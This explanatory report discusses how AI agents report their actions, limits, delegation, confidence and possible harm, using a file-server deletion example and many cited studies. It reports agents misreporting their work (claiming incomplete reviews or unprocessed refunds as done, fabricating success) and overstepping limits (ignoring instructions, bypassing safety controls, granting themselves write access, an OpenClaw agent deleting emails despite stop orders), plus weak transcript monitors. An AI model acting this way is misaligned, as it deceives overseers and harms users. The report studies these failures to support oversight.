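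Claims of completion are an even bigger problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. Each collection was small enough for the model to take in all at once. They also asked the agents to report how they had decided what to cover. The logs showed that in 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent had seen no distinctive line from at least one file.

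Agents admitted the gap in about a fifth of these incomplete reviews. In the rest, they either claimed the review was complete or did not mention that anything was missing. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, while agents that had looked at every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but they had warned readers that the review was incomplete.

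Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the state of a database in simulated customer service. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it had processed a refund when the database contained none. The table lists these results alongside those of other studies.

| Study | Tasks | Models | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | File reviews | 12, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol | 53% of incomplete reviews claimed to be complete |
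| Advani | Airline and retail customer service | 8 model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 45% of failures (airline) and 48% (retail) |
| Advani | Personal apps, such as email and payments | 4 older model families, including GPT-4o | 76% of failures in which the agent recorded a status |
| Zhao and colleagues | Command-line tasks | 7, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 26% of failures included fabricated success |
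| Tang and colleagues | Real coding sessions | Often not recorded | 23% of episodes in which a developer objected |

All these percentages describe work that had already gone wrong, so they don't measure how often reports are false overall. In Advani's customer-service data, which also include telecom tasks, about 6% of all runs ended in a false claim of success. In the file reviews, 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made their tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rate for easier work is probably lower. But the problem doesn't seem to be disappearing. Tang and colleagues found that developers objected less often per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of their objections.

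Advani tested whether a second language model could catch false claims by reading the transcript, using five models and several prompts on the customer-service tasks. None scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, largely because the models took confident closing words as a sign of success. False claims were far rarer in the telecom tasks, at 3% of failures. This may be because the simulated customer could check the result independently in those tasks, though Advani cautions that one domain is not enough to establish the cause.

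Subagents do not solve the problem either. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use them, the agents covered more files, but in between 83% and 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, they did not disclose the gap. If subagents did part of the work, the main agent should therefore state in its progress report which of their claims it has verified.

Where possible, the runtime should determine whether a task is done from evidence, for example by counting the files the agent opened or measuring the free space on a disk. Where it can't, the report should read "the agent believes this is done" and cite whatever evidence exists. Reviewers should be most suspicious when an agent reports success after a long struggle. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 84% of fabrications began at or after the point from which the agent never recovered.

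### Structured fields or short prose?

Fixed fields work well for reporting an agent's plan and phase because a program can read them and alert a supervisor when the phase changes or a field is empty. Armesto and Kolb similarly argue for recording the whole task in typed fields so that people can see what is still unresolved. Prose also doesn't reliably show what an agent is about to do. *Graphectory Viewer* reports that agents sometimes wrote very little reasoning before running complicated commands and a lot before running trivial ones.

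On the other hand, a label such as "executing" covers both renaming a file and destroying an archive. A reviewer with two minutes may learn more from one good sentence than from six boxes on a form, and the agent needs a sentence to explain how a command is supposed to serve the manager's purpose.

An agent can also misreport in a fixed field, so a field is more trustworthy than a sentence only if someone or something other than the agent can check its value. In Advani's tests with personal apps, the agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database field, and most of those that failed still recorded "success". Two other agent designs recorded "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome.

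The best arrangement is probably a mix of fields and sentences. The task as given, the phase, the status of each planned step and the links to evidence belong in fields, because the runtime can fill them in or compare them with the log. The agent's interpretation of the task and its reason for the action need a sentence each. Sato's draft also has separate fields for the goal and the reasoning. None of these studies had reviewers try both formats, so this is a design judgement rather than an experimental finding.

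### The goal and phase of the file-server command

With these entries, the first part of the action report for the deletion might look like this.

| Entry | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task as given | "Free space by deleting backups older than 90 days. Don't touch the legal department's folder." | The manager's message, copied by the runtime |
| Interpretation | Delete every backup made more than 90 days ago, outside the legal folder, and keep every newer one | The agent |
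| Subgoal | Delete the folders last modified more than 90 days ago | The agent |
| Reason for this action | The command selects folders by modification date, which should match the date of the backup | The agent |
| Phase | Executing, for the first time | The agent; the log shows that all earlier calls only read data |
| Progress | Done: listed the folders and read their modification dates. Not done: compared those dates with the backup program's records. Changes from the plan: none | The agent, with links to the log |

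Even if the agent noticed nothing wrong, the administrator can see that the interpretation depends on when a backup was *made*, while the subgoal depends on when a folder was *modified*. In its reason, the agent assumes that the two dates match, and the progress entry shows that it hasn't checked. The administrator should refuse the command for now and send the agent back to the investigating stage to compare the dates of all 412 folders with the backup program's records.

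## How should an agent report the limits it is working under?

For each limit, an action report should state its source, what enforces it and how close the action comes to it. The runtime should keep this list of limits, because an agent can lose an instruction during a long session and will then leave it out of its own account. An agent that hands work to a subagent should pass on the same limits or tighter ones, and the report should state who delegated what to whom.

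### Source, enforcement and distance

The limits on the file-server agent can come from five sources. The IT manager's *instruction* set the 90-day limit and protected the legal department's folder. A company *policy* may, for example, require at least one backup for every department. The account's *technical permissions* let the agent delete anything inside the backup directory and nothing outside it. The agent may also have a *budget or deadline*, such as finishing before the nightly backup starts at 10 p.m. The *law* in many countries requires companies to keep accounting records for several years, and an old backup may hold the only copy.

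A reviewer needs to know the source of a limit because it determines who can lift the limit. The manager can change 90 days to 60 with one message, but can't waive a legal duty to keep accounts. Knowing the source also lets the administrator look up the original wording and see whether the agent has misread it.

Some limits hold whatever the agent does, while others depend on the agent's compliance. At present, only the agent's compliance protects the legal department's folder. The agent excluded the folder in its deletion command, and one mistyped letter would undo that exclusion. If the administrator removed the account's access to the folder, the operating system would refuse the deletion however the agent wrote the command.

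An agent can also come close to breaking a limit without doing so, and a reviewer should check those cases first. The constraints part of the report might look like this.

| Limit | Source | What enforces it | How near the command comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only backups older than 90 days | Manager's instruction | The agent's compliance | Unknown: the newest folder was modified 91 days ago, but its backup may be more recent |
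| Leave the legal department's folder alone | Manager's instruction | The agent's compliance | Near: two folders elsewhere have "legal" in their names |
| Keep at least one backup per department | Company policy | A check in the runtime | Near: one department would have a single backup left |
| Delete nothing outside the backup directory | Technical permission | The operating system | Not near: all 412 folders are inside it |
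| Finish before 10 p.m. | Deadline | A timer in the runtime | Not near: four hours remain |
| Keep accounting records as long as required | Law | The agent's compliance | Unknown: 38 folders belong to finance, and the agent has opened none of them |

The runtime can calculate several of these distances by counting folders or reading a clock. The first row's entry is "unknown" because the 91 days come from a modification date, not from the backup program's records.

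### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb propose a way to combine such limits into one decision. They call the set of actions an agent may take without asking its *delegation envelope*. An action belongs to the envelope only if it meets four conditions, which they call predicates:

- **Semantic (σ):** the action is what the principal asked for.
- **Evidentiary (ε):** the agent relied on acceptable evidence.
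- **Procedural (π):** the agent is using a permitted method.
- **Institutional (ι):** the agent has the authority to act.

If A is the set of actions available to the agent and ∧ means "and", the envelope D is:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

The agent may act inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must escalate or do nothing outside it. In the trip-rebooking example, the agent must use flight listings less than 15 minutes old. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. Even then, it may only hold a seat and draft a message to the traveller, not buy the ticket.

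The file-server command has a problem with each condition. The manager wanted old backups deleted, but the command may delete recent ones. Modification dates are poor evidence when the backup program keeps its own records. The deletion can't be undone, although the agent could have moved the folders to a holding area first. The IT manager runs the server but may not have the authority to delete finance's records. Separating these problems helps because each has a different remedy. The agent can compare the dates itself, but only a person can supply missing authority.

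Agents are rarely certain that all four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb also give a version with probabilities. An action is inside the envelope if:

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

Here R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is the required probability, which may rise with severity but never fall. If the agent is 95% sure of each of the four conditions and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. That would be enough to rename a folder if renaming requires 80%, but not to permanently delete 412 folders if permanent deletion requires 99%. To reach 99%, the agent would have to be about 99.75% sure of each condition.

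Armesto and Kolb report no experiment with the envelope. They don't say how to set the thresholds, and if the agent supplies the probabilities, they are only declared. The formula also doesn't determine how close to the fare cap an agent should get before it asks, because an action is either in the set or not. A designer has to choose that margin, which is another reason to report distances. "Authorised" here means only that the action complies with the policy in force, which may itself be bad.

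### How agents overstep their limits

Users often complain that agents exceed their limits. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. They read samples of the posts, with help from a language model, and sorted the complaints into 23 kinds of failure. A language model then searched the whole collection and found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 posts. When the researchers checked a sample, the failures the model had found were usually correct, but it had missed about a third of the failures reported there.

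These are the kinds of failure that bear most directly on limits.

| Failure | What the agent does | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | Ignores an explicit instruction about how to work | 13.0% |
| Scope expansion | Takes on work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Under-escalation | Takes a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking | 4.2% |
| Security circumvention | Bypasses or disables a safety control | 1.3% |
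| Over-escalation | Asks when it should simply have acted | 1.2% |
| Role boundary violation | Makes changes when its role was to plan or advise | 0.8% |
| Unsanctioned delegation | Creates subagents, or gives them powers, without authority | 0.6% |

The shares show what people post about, which is a poor guide to how often each failure happens. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios and said whether the same thing had happened to them. The ranking of failures in the posts had almost no correlation with the ranking in the survey (0.03). Only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, so the survey figures are rough too.

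Participants in the survey tended to rate a failure as more serious if they also expected it to be hard to notice. They rated under-escalation, security circumvention and unsanctioned delegation as both serious and hard to notice. So a company can't count on its reviewers to notice unaided when an agent oversteps a limit, and the runtime should check each action against the limits where it can.

Two of the scenarios, which a language model wrote from real posts, show how these failures happen. In one, a user tells a coding agent to work only in the directory for a payments service. The agent edits a file in another project, then does it again a few minutes after the user reminds it of the limit. In the other, an agent is allowed to change files only in one directory, but it runs a command that gives it write access to a settings file elsewhere. The user thought file permissions enforced the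 limit, but the agent could change them. A report should therefore list a limit as enforced only if the agent cannot remove it.

After a failure, users sometimes change the agent's instructions instead of enforcing the limit. This was the most common long-term remedy among participants who had experienced the failure they rated, at 36% of remedies. Those who had only imagined the failure were more inclined to change permissions. Better instructions may well help, but they work only if the agent follows them.

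### Which limits people try to set

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes orders through chat apps. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by its users. The model labeled each post by what the user cared about, which part of the agent was involved and whether the user got what they wanted. When users wrote about cost, privacy or oversight, they focused on the rules they had set about what the agent could spend, what it could reach and when it had to ask.

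Users were least often satisfied with spending limits. They got what they wanted in 35% of posts about what the agent consumed or was billed for, 44% of posts about values such as security and privacy, which depend on what the agent can reach, and 68% of posts about approval points. These are percentages of posts rather than people, and they reflect how users felt, not how often a limit held.

The difference probably has to do with timing. A user can decide which files an agent may reach before it starts, as one did by running OpenClaw on a rented server, away from personal files. But costs build up while the agent works. Another user had set an alert at 40,000 tokens (the small pieces of text by which providers charge) and still saw single messages use more than 100,000. This user already knew the 40,000 figure. Instead of repeating it, the agent should report the amount spent so far, taken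 from the provider's meter, and the likely cost of the next step.

Ma and colleagues also separate three kinds of oversight that people often confuse. A *gate* is a limit the user sets once and doesn't have to watch, such as one user's rule that nothing goes out without a human. A *record* lets the user check afterwards what the agent did. A *request* needs an answer while the agent is working, and users complained about requests that repeated questions they had already answered or appeared where they couldn't respond. A list of limits in an action report is a record, so it can't block an action by itself.

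### How an agent can lose an instruction

A language model works only from the text that the runtime sends it at each step, and that text has a maximum length, called the *context window*. During a long session, instructions, tool calls and results fill the window. Many runtimes then use *compaction*, which means they have a model summarise the session and send the summary in place of the older text. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer receives it and has no sign that anything is missing. Prohibitions may be especially easy to lose, because a summary mostly covers what happened, and obeying a prohibition leaves no event to summarise.

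Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, believes this happened to her in February 2026. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails in bulk. A screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and that she told it to stop three times over the next three minutes while it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

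Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue lost her entire inbox, but the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The OECD summary is AI-generated, so neither figure is certain.

The cause is also uncertain. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction as a result. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. Compaction doesn't obviously explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, since she sent them during the deletion. Perhaps the software didn't pass new messages to the model until the model had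 finished, but that is a guess.

A list of active limits might not have helped. If the agent had written the list from its working text after compaction, the rule would have been missing there too. Yue might have noticed the gap, but only if she had read the list carefully and remembered what should be on it, because a missing line is much harder to spot than a wrong one.

A list kept by the runtime would have been more useful. The runtime could have saved her instruction when she typed it and shown it next to the first deletion to make the contradiction plain. It could also have checked whether the instruction was still in the text it was sending to the model, and restored it if it was missing. A report could include the result as a derived field, such as "in the model's current text: no".

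Even that would not have saved the emails unless something blocked the command, such as an email permission that let the agent read messages but not delete them. Yue had reason to think she didn't need such a block, because her rule had worked without one for weeks on a small test inbox. But if her explanation is right, that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so those weeks never tested the rule under the conditions in which it failed. A reviewer shouldn't treat a limit as enforced just because the agent has obeyed it so far.

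### Passing limits to subagents

An agent that hands part of its task to a subagent can lose a limit in much the same way. The subagent may see only what the main agent writes to it, so if the main agent leaves out the rule about the legal department, the subagent can't know about it. The subagent may also get broader access than the main agent has, which Mittal and colleagues include in their description of unsanctioned delegation.

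Tomašev and colleagues propose that authority should only narrow as it passes down a chain of agents. An agent would give each subagent access to only the resources it needs for its part of the work, and could also restrict what the subagent does with them, for instance to reading certain rows of a database. This would limit the damage from a mistake or a break-in at the end of the chain. They also suggest rules about which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent that is good at deleting folders may be a poor judge of whether another agent should be allowed to delete them. In doubtful cases, an outside checker would approve the transfer.

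On the file server, the handovers might look like this.

| From | To | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| IT manager | Main agent | Delete backups older than 90 days, except the legal department's |
| Main agent | Engineering subagent | Delete engineering's backups older than 90 days |
| Main agent | Finance subagent | List finance's backups and delete nothing |

A subagent should attach its line of this table, and the lines above it, to each action it takes. If the engineering subagent deletes the wrong folder, an investigator can then see whether the manager's instruction was wrong, the main agent passed it on badly, or the subagent disobeyed. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, which requires linked records across the agents. They add that no user can be expected to audit every subagent in a long chain, so at set points an agent would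 have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the user for fresh authority. The researchers have not tested these proposals.

The runtime can check fairly easily that a subagent's permissions are no wider than the main agent's, by comparing the folders and operations each may use. Limits written in ordinary language are harder to check. If the main agent rewrites "backups older than 90 days" as "old backups", it has loosened the limit without changing any permission. It is safer for the runtime to copy the manager's words into the subagent's instructions.

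A task can still be unsafe when each subagent's authority is narrow. Armesto and Kolb point out that an institution may allow each of several steps but prohibit the combination, such as one person both drafting and approving a payment. Suppose the company keeps two copies of each backup, and each of two subagents may delete one copy if the other still exists. If both check at the same moment and then delete different copies, the backup is lost even though neither subagent broke its rule. The runtime has to apply a limit such as keeping at least one copy to all the subagents together, and each report should show how close their combined actions come to that limit.

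## What does an agent's stated confidence mean, and how accurate is it?

A confidence figure has meaning only when the agent attaches it to a statement that can turn out true or false. Researchers who compare agents' figures with results find that the figures are mostly too high and often fail to distinguish attempts that will succeed from those that won't. A record of past results can correct figures that are too high. When the figures don't distinguish likely successes from likely failures, a short list of specific doubts may help a reviewer more than any number.

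### Confident of what?

If the file-server agent reports only "90% confident", the administrator could read this in at least four ways. A fuller report might look like this, with invented figures.

| Statement | Agent's confidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has understood the request | 95% | The manager's answer to a question |
| The command will run without an error | 99% | The result of running it |
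| The command will achieve the goal: all 412 folders hold backups older than 90 days | 90% | The backup program's records |
| The agent has permission to delete all 412 folders | 75% | An answer from whoever is responsible for finance's records |

The 99% is the least useful of these figures, because a command can run without errors and still delete the wrong folders. An agent could correctly put it in a field labelled "confidence", but the administrator would probably take it as a prediction about the outcome.

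The deletion is right only if all four statements are true. The chance of that is at most 75%, the lowest figure in the table, and at least 59%, which is the chance if no two statements can be false together (100 − 5 − 1 − 10 − 25). So the agent can be 90% sure that it has picked the right folders even though the deletion has at most a 75% chance of being right.

People can also see what an agent should do next if it reports a separate figure for each source of doubt instead of one combined figure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) matches each source with a remedy. An agent should ask about an ambiguous request, look up a missing fact, and repeat or cross-check a query to an unreliable tool.

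The agent should also state whether its confidence applies to one step or the whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) notes that researchers have mostly trained models to judge whether their current answer or step is correct. Someone deciding whether an agent should continue needs the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. The file-server agent could be almost certain that it has listed a directory correctly while working towards a deletion that nobody wants.

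### Calibration and what it leaves out

An agent has good *calibration* if the statements it makes with 90% confidence turn out true 90% of the time, those it makes with 60% confidence turn out true 60% of the time, and so on. To measure this, researchers sort the statements into groups with similar confidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between a group's confidence and its success rate, with larger groups counting for more:

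ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate_b − mean confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of statements in group b, and N is the total number of statements. The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between each stated probability c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

Lower is better for both measures. Suppose an agent reports 0.9 for each of 100 actions and 70 of them succeed. The calibration gap is 20 percentage points. Each success adds 0.01 to the sum and each failure adds 0.81, so the Brier score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. If the agent had reported 0.7 every time, the gap would be zero and the score would be (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21.

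If 70 of an agent's 100 actions succeed, reporting 0.7 every time gives perfect calibration but doesn't help a reviewer find the 30 that will fail. To help, the agent has to report lower confidence for actions that will fail than for those that will succeed. Researchers usually measure how well it does this with the *AUROC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every success had a higher figure than every failure.

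| What the agent reports for the same 100 actions | Calibration gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 every time | 20 points | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for 60 actions (54 succeed) and 0.4 for 40 actions (16 succeed) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

A reviewer with time to examine 40 actions would find 24 of the 30 failures by choosing the actions the agent marked 0.4, but only about 12 by choosing at random.

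An average can also hide overconfidence. An agent may be well calibrated overall because it renames thousands of files correctly, but still be overconfident about deletions. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found overconfidence in the later stages of a run that didn't show up when they pooled all the stages. A company should therefore calculate these measures separately for different kinds of action.

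Errors in a test can distort the measures too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of 50 airline tasks from a customer-service test because they had wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. The agents' calibration looked much better on the remaining tasks, since an agent that is confident and right appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

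### Small doubts over a long task

If a task has 50 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The same arithmetic applies within a single command. An agent that is 99.9% sure of each of the 412 folders should be only about 66% sure of all of them, if its errors are independent.

Errors like these are rarely independent. A copying program that preserves old dates would probably do so for many folders at once, so the agent's selection is likely to contain either no recent backups or dozens of them. The chance that every folder is right is therefore higher than 66%, but a failure would affect more folders.

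Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show how far off an estimate can be when it comes from multiplying the success probabilities of individual steps. Suppose an agent takes two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and the same coin toss decides both. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time, but if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the probabilities gives 25% in both cases. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, they found that successes tended to occur together, so multiplying the steps' average success rates gave too low an estimate for sequences of more than a few steps.

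Multiplying an agent's confidence figures for the steps of a task gives the exact probability that every step succeeds if each figure is the chance that a step succeeds *given that all the earlier ones did*. But an agent often can't tell whether its earlier steps succeeded, and it can sometimes repair one that failed. Asking the agent for the probability that the whole task will succeed is therefore better than multiplying its figures for the steps.

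### Measurements of agents' confidence

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. A separate agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. It made one estimate before the work began, others from the record of the unfinished run, and one from the finished code. It could read the code but not run it.

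| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Halfway | Three-quarters through | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell about as much during runs that went on to succeed as during runs that failed, so a supervisor could learn almost nothing from a falling estimate. Estimates made after the run were little better than guessing at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made beforehand did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Plausible-looking finished code may have reassured the reviewing agent too much.

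Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, instead asked the working agent itself how confident it was after every tool call, testing ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on a different set of programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 fell in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The results probably differ in part because a fresh agent, told to look for signs of confusion, reads a run more sceptically than the agent that produced it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with all three methods it tested, and suggests that an agent tends to justify an action once it has committed to it.

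Models are more overconfident on hard tasks. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), twelve models overestimated their success on hard tasks by between 20 and 63 percentage points on average. On standard tasks, their estimates ranged from slightly too low to 41 points too high.

Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for their confidence at the end of each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, especially Claude models. They were also generally better at telling successes from failures on the customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The large gaps in the table above may therefore overstate how overconfident current agents are, but picking out the failures remains difficult.

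Current models can still be confidently wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested how well models from six companies, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5, answered questions as agents. The models gave 72% of their wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or more out of 100, and only 9% with a confidence below 50. GPT-5.6-sol rated almost all its answers at 90 or above, so its ratings were little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

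Stated confidence can be quite informative at the end of some tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) research difficult questions and give a confidence figure at every step. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through, stayed below 0.70 until 90% of the run was over, and rose to 0.85 at the end.

Li and colleagues attribute the late rise to how often agents change direction. On one set of web-research questions, 87% of runs included at least one change, and the average was 8.5 per run. An agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador gave confidence figures between 55% and 70% during its first four searches. It changed direction twice during those searches, so some of the early figures were for approaches it later abandoned. By the end, it had a name it could compare with every clue in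 the question. A reviewer who can't run a program has no comparable way to check it, which may be why final estimates did so much worse on programming tasks.

The number of steps an agent has taken can be about as good a guide to how its task is going as the agent's own assessment. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, stated confidence did not consistently beat an estimate that used only the step number. Hathidara found that the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 in three simulated environments. After special training, a model's stated confidence predicted failure better than these two measures in only one of the three. It therefore makes sense for the runtime to display the step count next to the agent's stated confidence.

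### Other ways to get a number

Asking the agent is the easiest way to get a confidence figure, and the table compares several alternatives. Only rows from the same study are directly comparable, because the tasks differ between studies.

| Method | Extra cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent when it finishes | A few words of output | AUROC of 0.74 to 0.92 on research questions (Li and colleagues) |
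| Run the task eight times and compare the answers | Seven more runs | The best measure reached 0.78 to 0.86 and was worse than asking in four of six comparisons (Li and colleagues) |
| Have a second agent review the result | $0.23 per task | AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58; ECE of 37 to 66 points (Kaddour and colleagues) |
| Have a second agent look for bugs | $0.52 per task | AUROC of 0.55 to 0.64; ECE of 24 to 53 points (Kaddour and colleagues) |
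| Use the success rate on similar past tasks | Keeping records and checking outcomes | Good calibration if the tasks really are similar; no separation within a group of tasks |

When a model is asked how likely it is to succeed, its answer depends on how the question is worded. In *Beyond Confidence*, eleven of the twelve models overestimated their success less on standard tasks when asked about their ability instead of their confidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) describes asking each model five times before a task and averaging the answers. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't remove a bias that all five answers share.

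*Repeated sampling* treats agreement between runs as a sign that the answer is right. It suits research questions better than actions, because an agent can't delete the same folders eight times. The runtime could request eight versions of the command without running any, but the agent might well select folders by modification date in all eight, and their agreement would make a shared mistake look reliable. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) compared asking, sampling and two other methods, and found systematic overconfidence in all three models it tested. Making the models' output more or less random hardly changed this.

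*A second agent* helps more when its job is to find faults. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, searching for bugs lowered the estimates for good and bad code by almost the same amount, so it improved calibration but not separation. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration for this model by fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success, which reduced the ECE to one point. But the original estimates hardly separated good code from bad, so the corrected ones couldn't either. For Gemini and Claude, the search lowered the estimates more when the code was bad, though these differences could be due to chance. Choosing a reviewer from another company didn't prevent overconfidence, since GPT and Gemini were also overconfident about each other's code.

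Using each model's overall success rate on these 100 tasks as the estimate every time would have given better Brier scores than any review method Kaddour and colleagues tested. The scores would have been 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, compared with 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 for the best review methods (lower is better). The comparison slightly favours the success rate, because a real company would have to estimate it from earlier tasks. The company would also need to know how those tasks turned out, and past success is a poor predictor of success on a new kind of task.

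Telling a model about its past results doesn't have the same effect. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming jobs, paying one dollar for each success and charging one dollar for each failure, and chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. After several jobs with visible results, every model still predicted it would succeed more than half the time. Some Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did learn to decline more jobs, which raised their profits. It is therefore safer for the runtime to calculate the success rate and report it as a derived field.

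Companies can also train a small program to predict success from the record of a run. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) did this using 48 measurements of the probabilities a model assigned to each piece of text it wrote. On one set of very hard questions, the calibration error fell from 66 points for the model's stated confidence to 3 for the program. AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so the program had mostly learned that success was rare. On two easier sets, the program was also clearly better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The method takes little compute, but it needs runs with known outcomes and access to the probabilities, which many companies don't provide. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predict success from a model's internal activity. Their method needs no extra questions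 or runs and outperformed measures that rely on the model's output, but they tested it only on small open models.

Another option is to train the agent itself to give more accurate confidence figures. Hathidara trained a small model on simulated household chores, rewarding it when its stated confidence matched the final outcome of each attempt. Its calibration error fell from 42 points to below 12. From its first step, the model could recognise many of the tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent could warn an administrator that deletions are risky for it without knowing whether a particular deletion will go wrong.

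### Numbers, words or a list of doubts

If an agent states its confidence as a number, someone can later check it against results and correct it. But "90%" looks more precise than most agents' estimates are, especially if an agent gives nearly the same figure every time.

A company could instead use words such as "low", "medium" and "high", which are quick to read and don't suggest false precision. But unless the company defines each word as a numerical range, nobody can tell whether "high" was justified, and two agents may use it differently. Words also don't make the estimate more accurate, and the confidence labels in the vehicle experiment did not improve people's decisions overall.

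When an agent explains its doubt, the reviewer knows what to investigate. In one task from Kaddour and colleagues, a program had to include an additional book identifier in its search results. A reviewing agent gave the change an 85% chance of being correct because it was small and followed the pattern of the existing code. Another agent, which searched for bugs, gave it 25% and explained that a different part of the program would still leave the identifier out of the results. The change did fail. From the 25% alone, a programmer would know to be careful, but would still have to find the fault that the explanation identified.

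An agent can also fill a list of doubts with trivial warnings or leave out a problem it didn't notice, so an empty list doesn't show that an action is safe. In another example from the same study, the agent that searched for bugs mentioned only "minor concerns" and gave code that failed an 85% chance of success. The advantage of named doubts is also a judgement based on examples like these, because the researchers tested agents' estimates, not how people used them.

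In the file server example, the agent could report its 90% confidence alongside the exact statement it applies to, and the runtime could add how often similar statements by this agent have been true. Below that, the agent should list its main doubts, such as the unchecked backup dates and the IT manager's uncertain authority over finance's records.

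## How should the possible harm of an action be described?

To describe possible harm, an action report should state what the action changes, how many people or systems it reaches, how severe the damage could be, whether anyone can undo it, and whether data leaves the organisation. A single label such as "high risk" doesn't show which of these is the problem. Some software already attaches risk labels to an agent's tools, but those labels cover everything a tool might do. To judge a particular call, a reviewer needs evidence, such as a list of the affected folders or a backup that someone has successfully restored.

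### Five parts of harm scope

The file-server agent could free space more safely by moving the 412 folders to a holding area on another server and leaving them there for 30 days, instead of deleting them. A holding area on the same disk would free no space. The table compares the two actions, and some of its details are invented.

| Part of harm scope | Delete the folders | Move them to a holding area |
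|---|---|---|
| What changes | 412 backup folders disappear | 412 folders change location, and their contents stay the same |
| Reach | Nine departments, and anyone whose records are in the backups | The same |
| Severity | High if a folder holds the only copy of something, otherwise low | Low: a delay for anyone who needs a folder |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo it on this server | Any administrator can undo it in about an hour, for 30 days |
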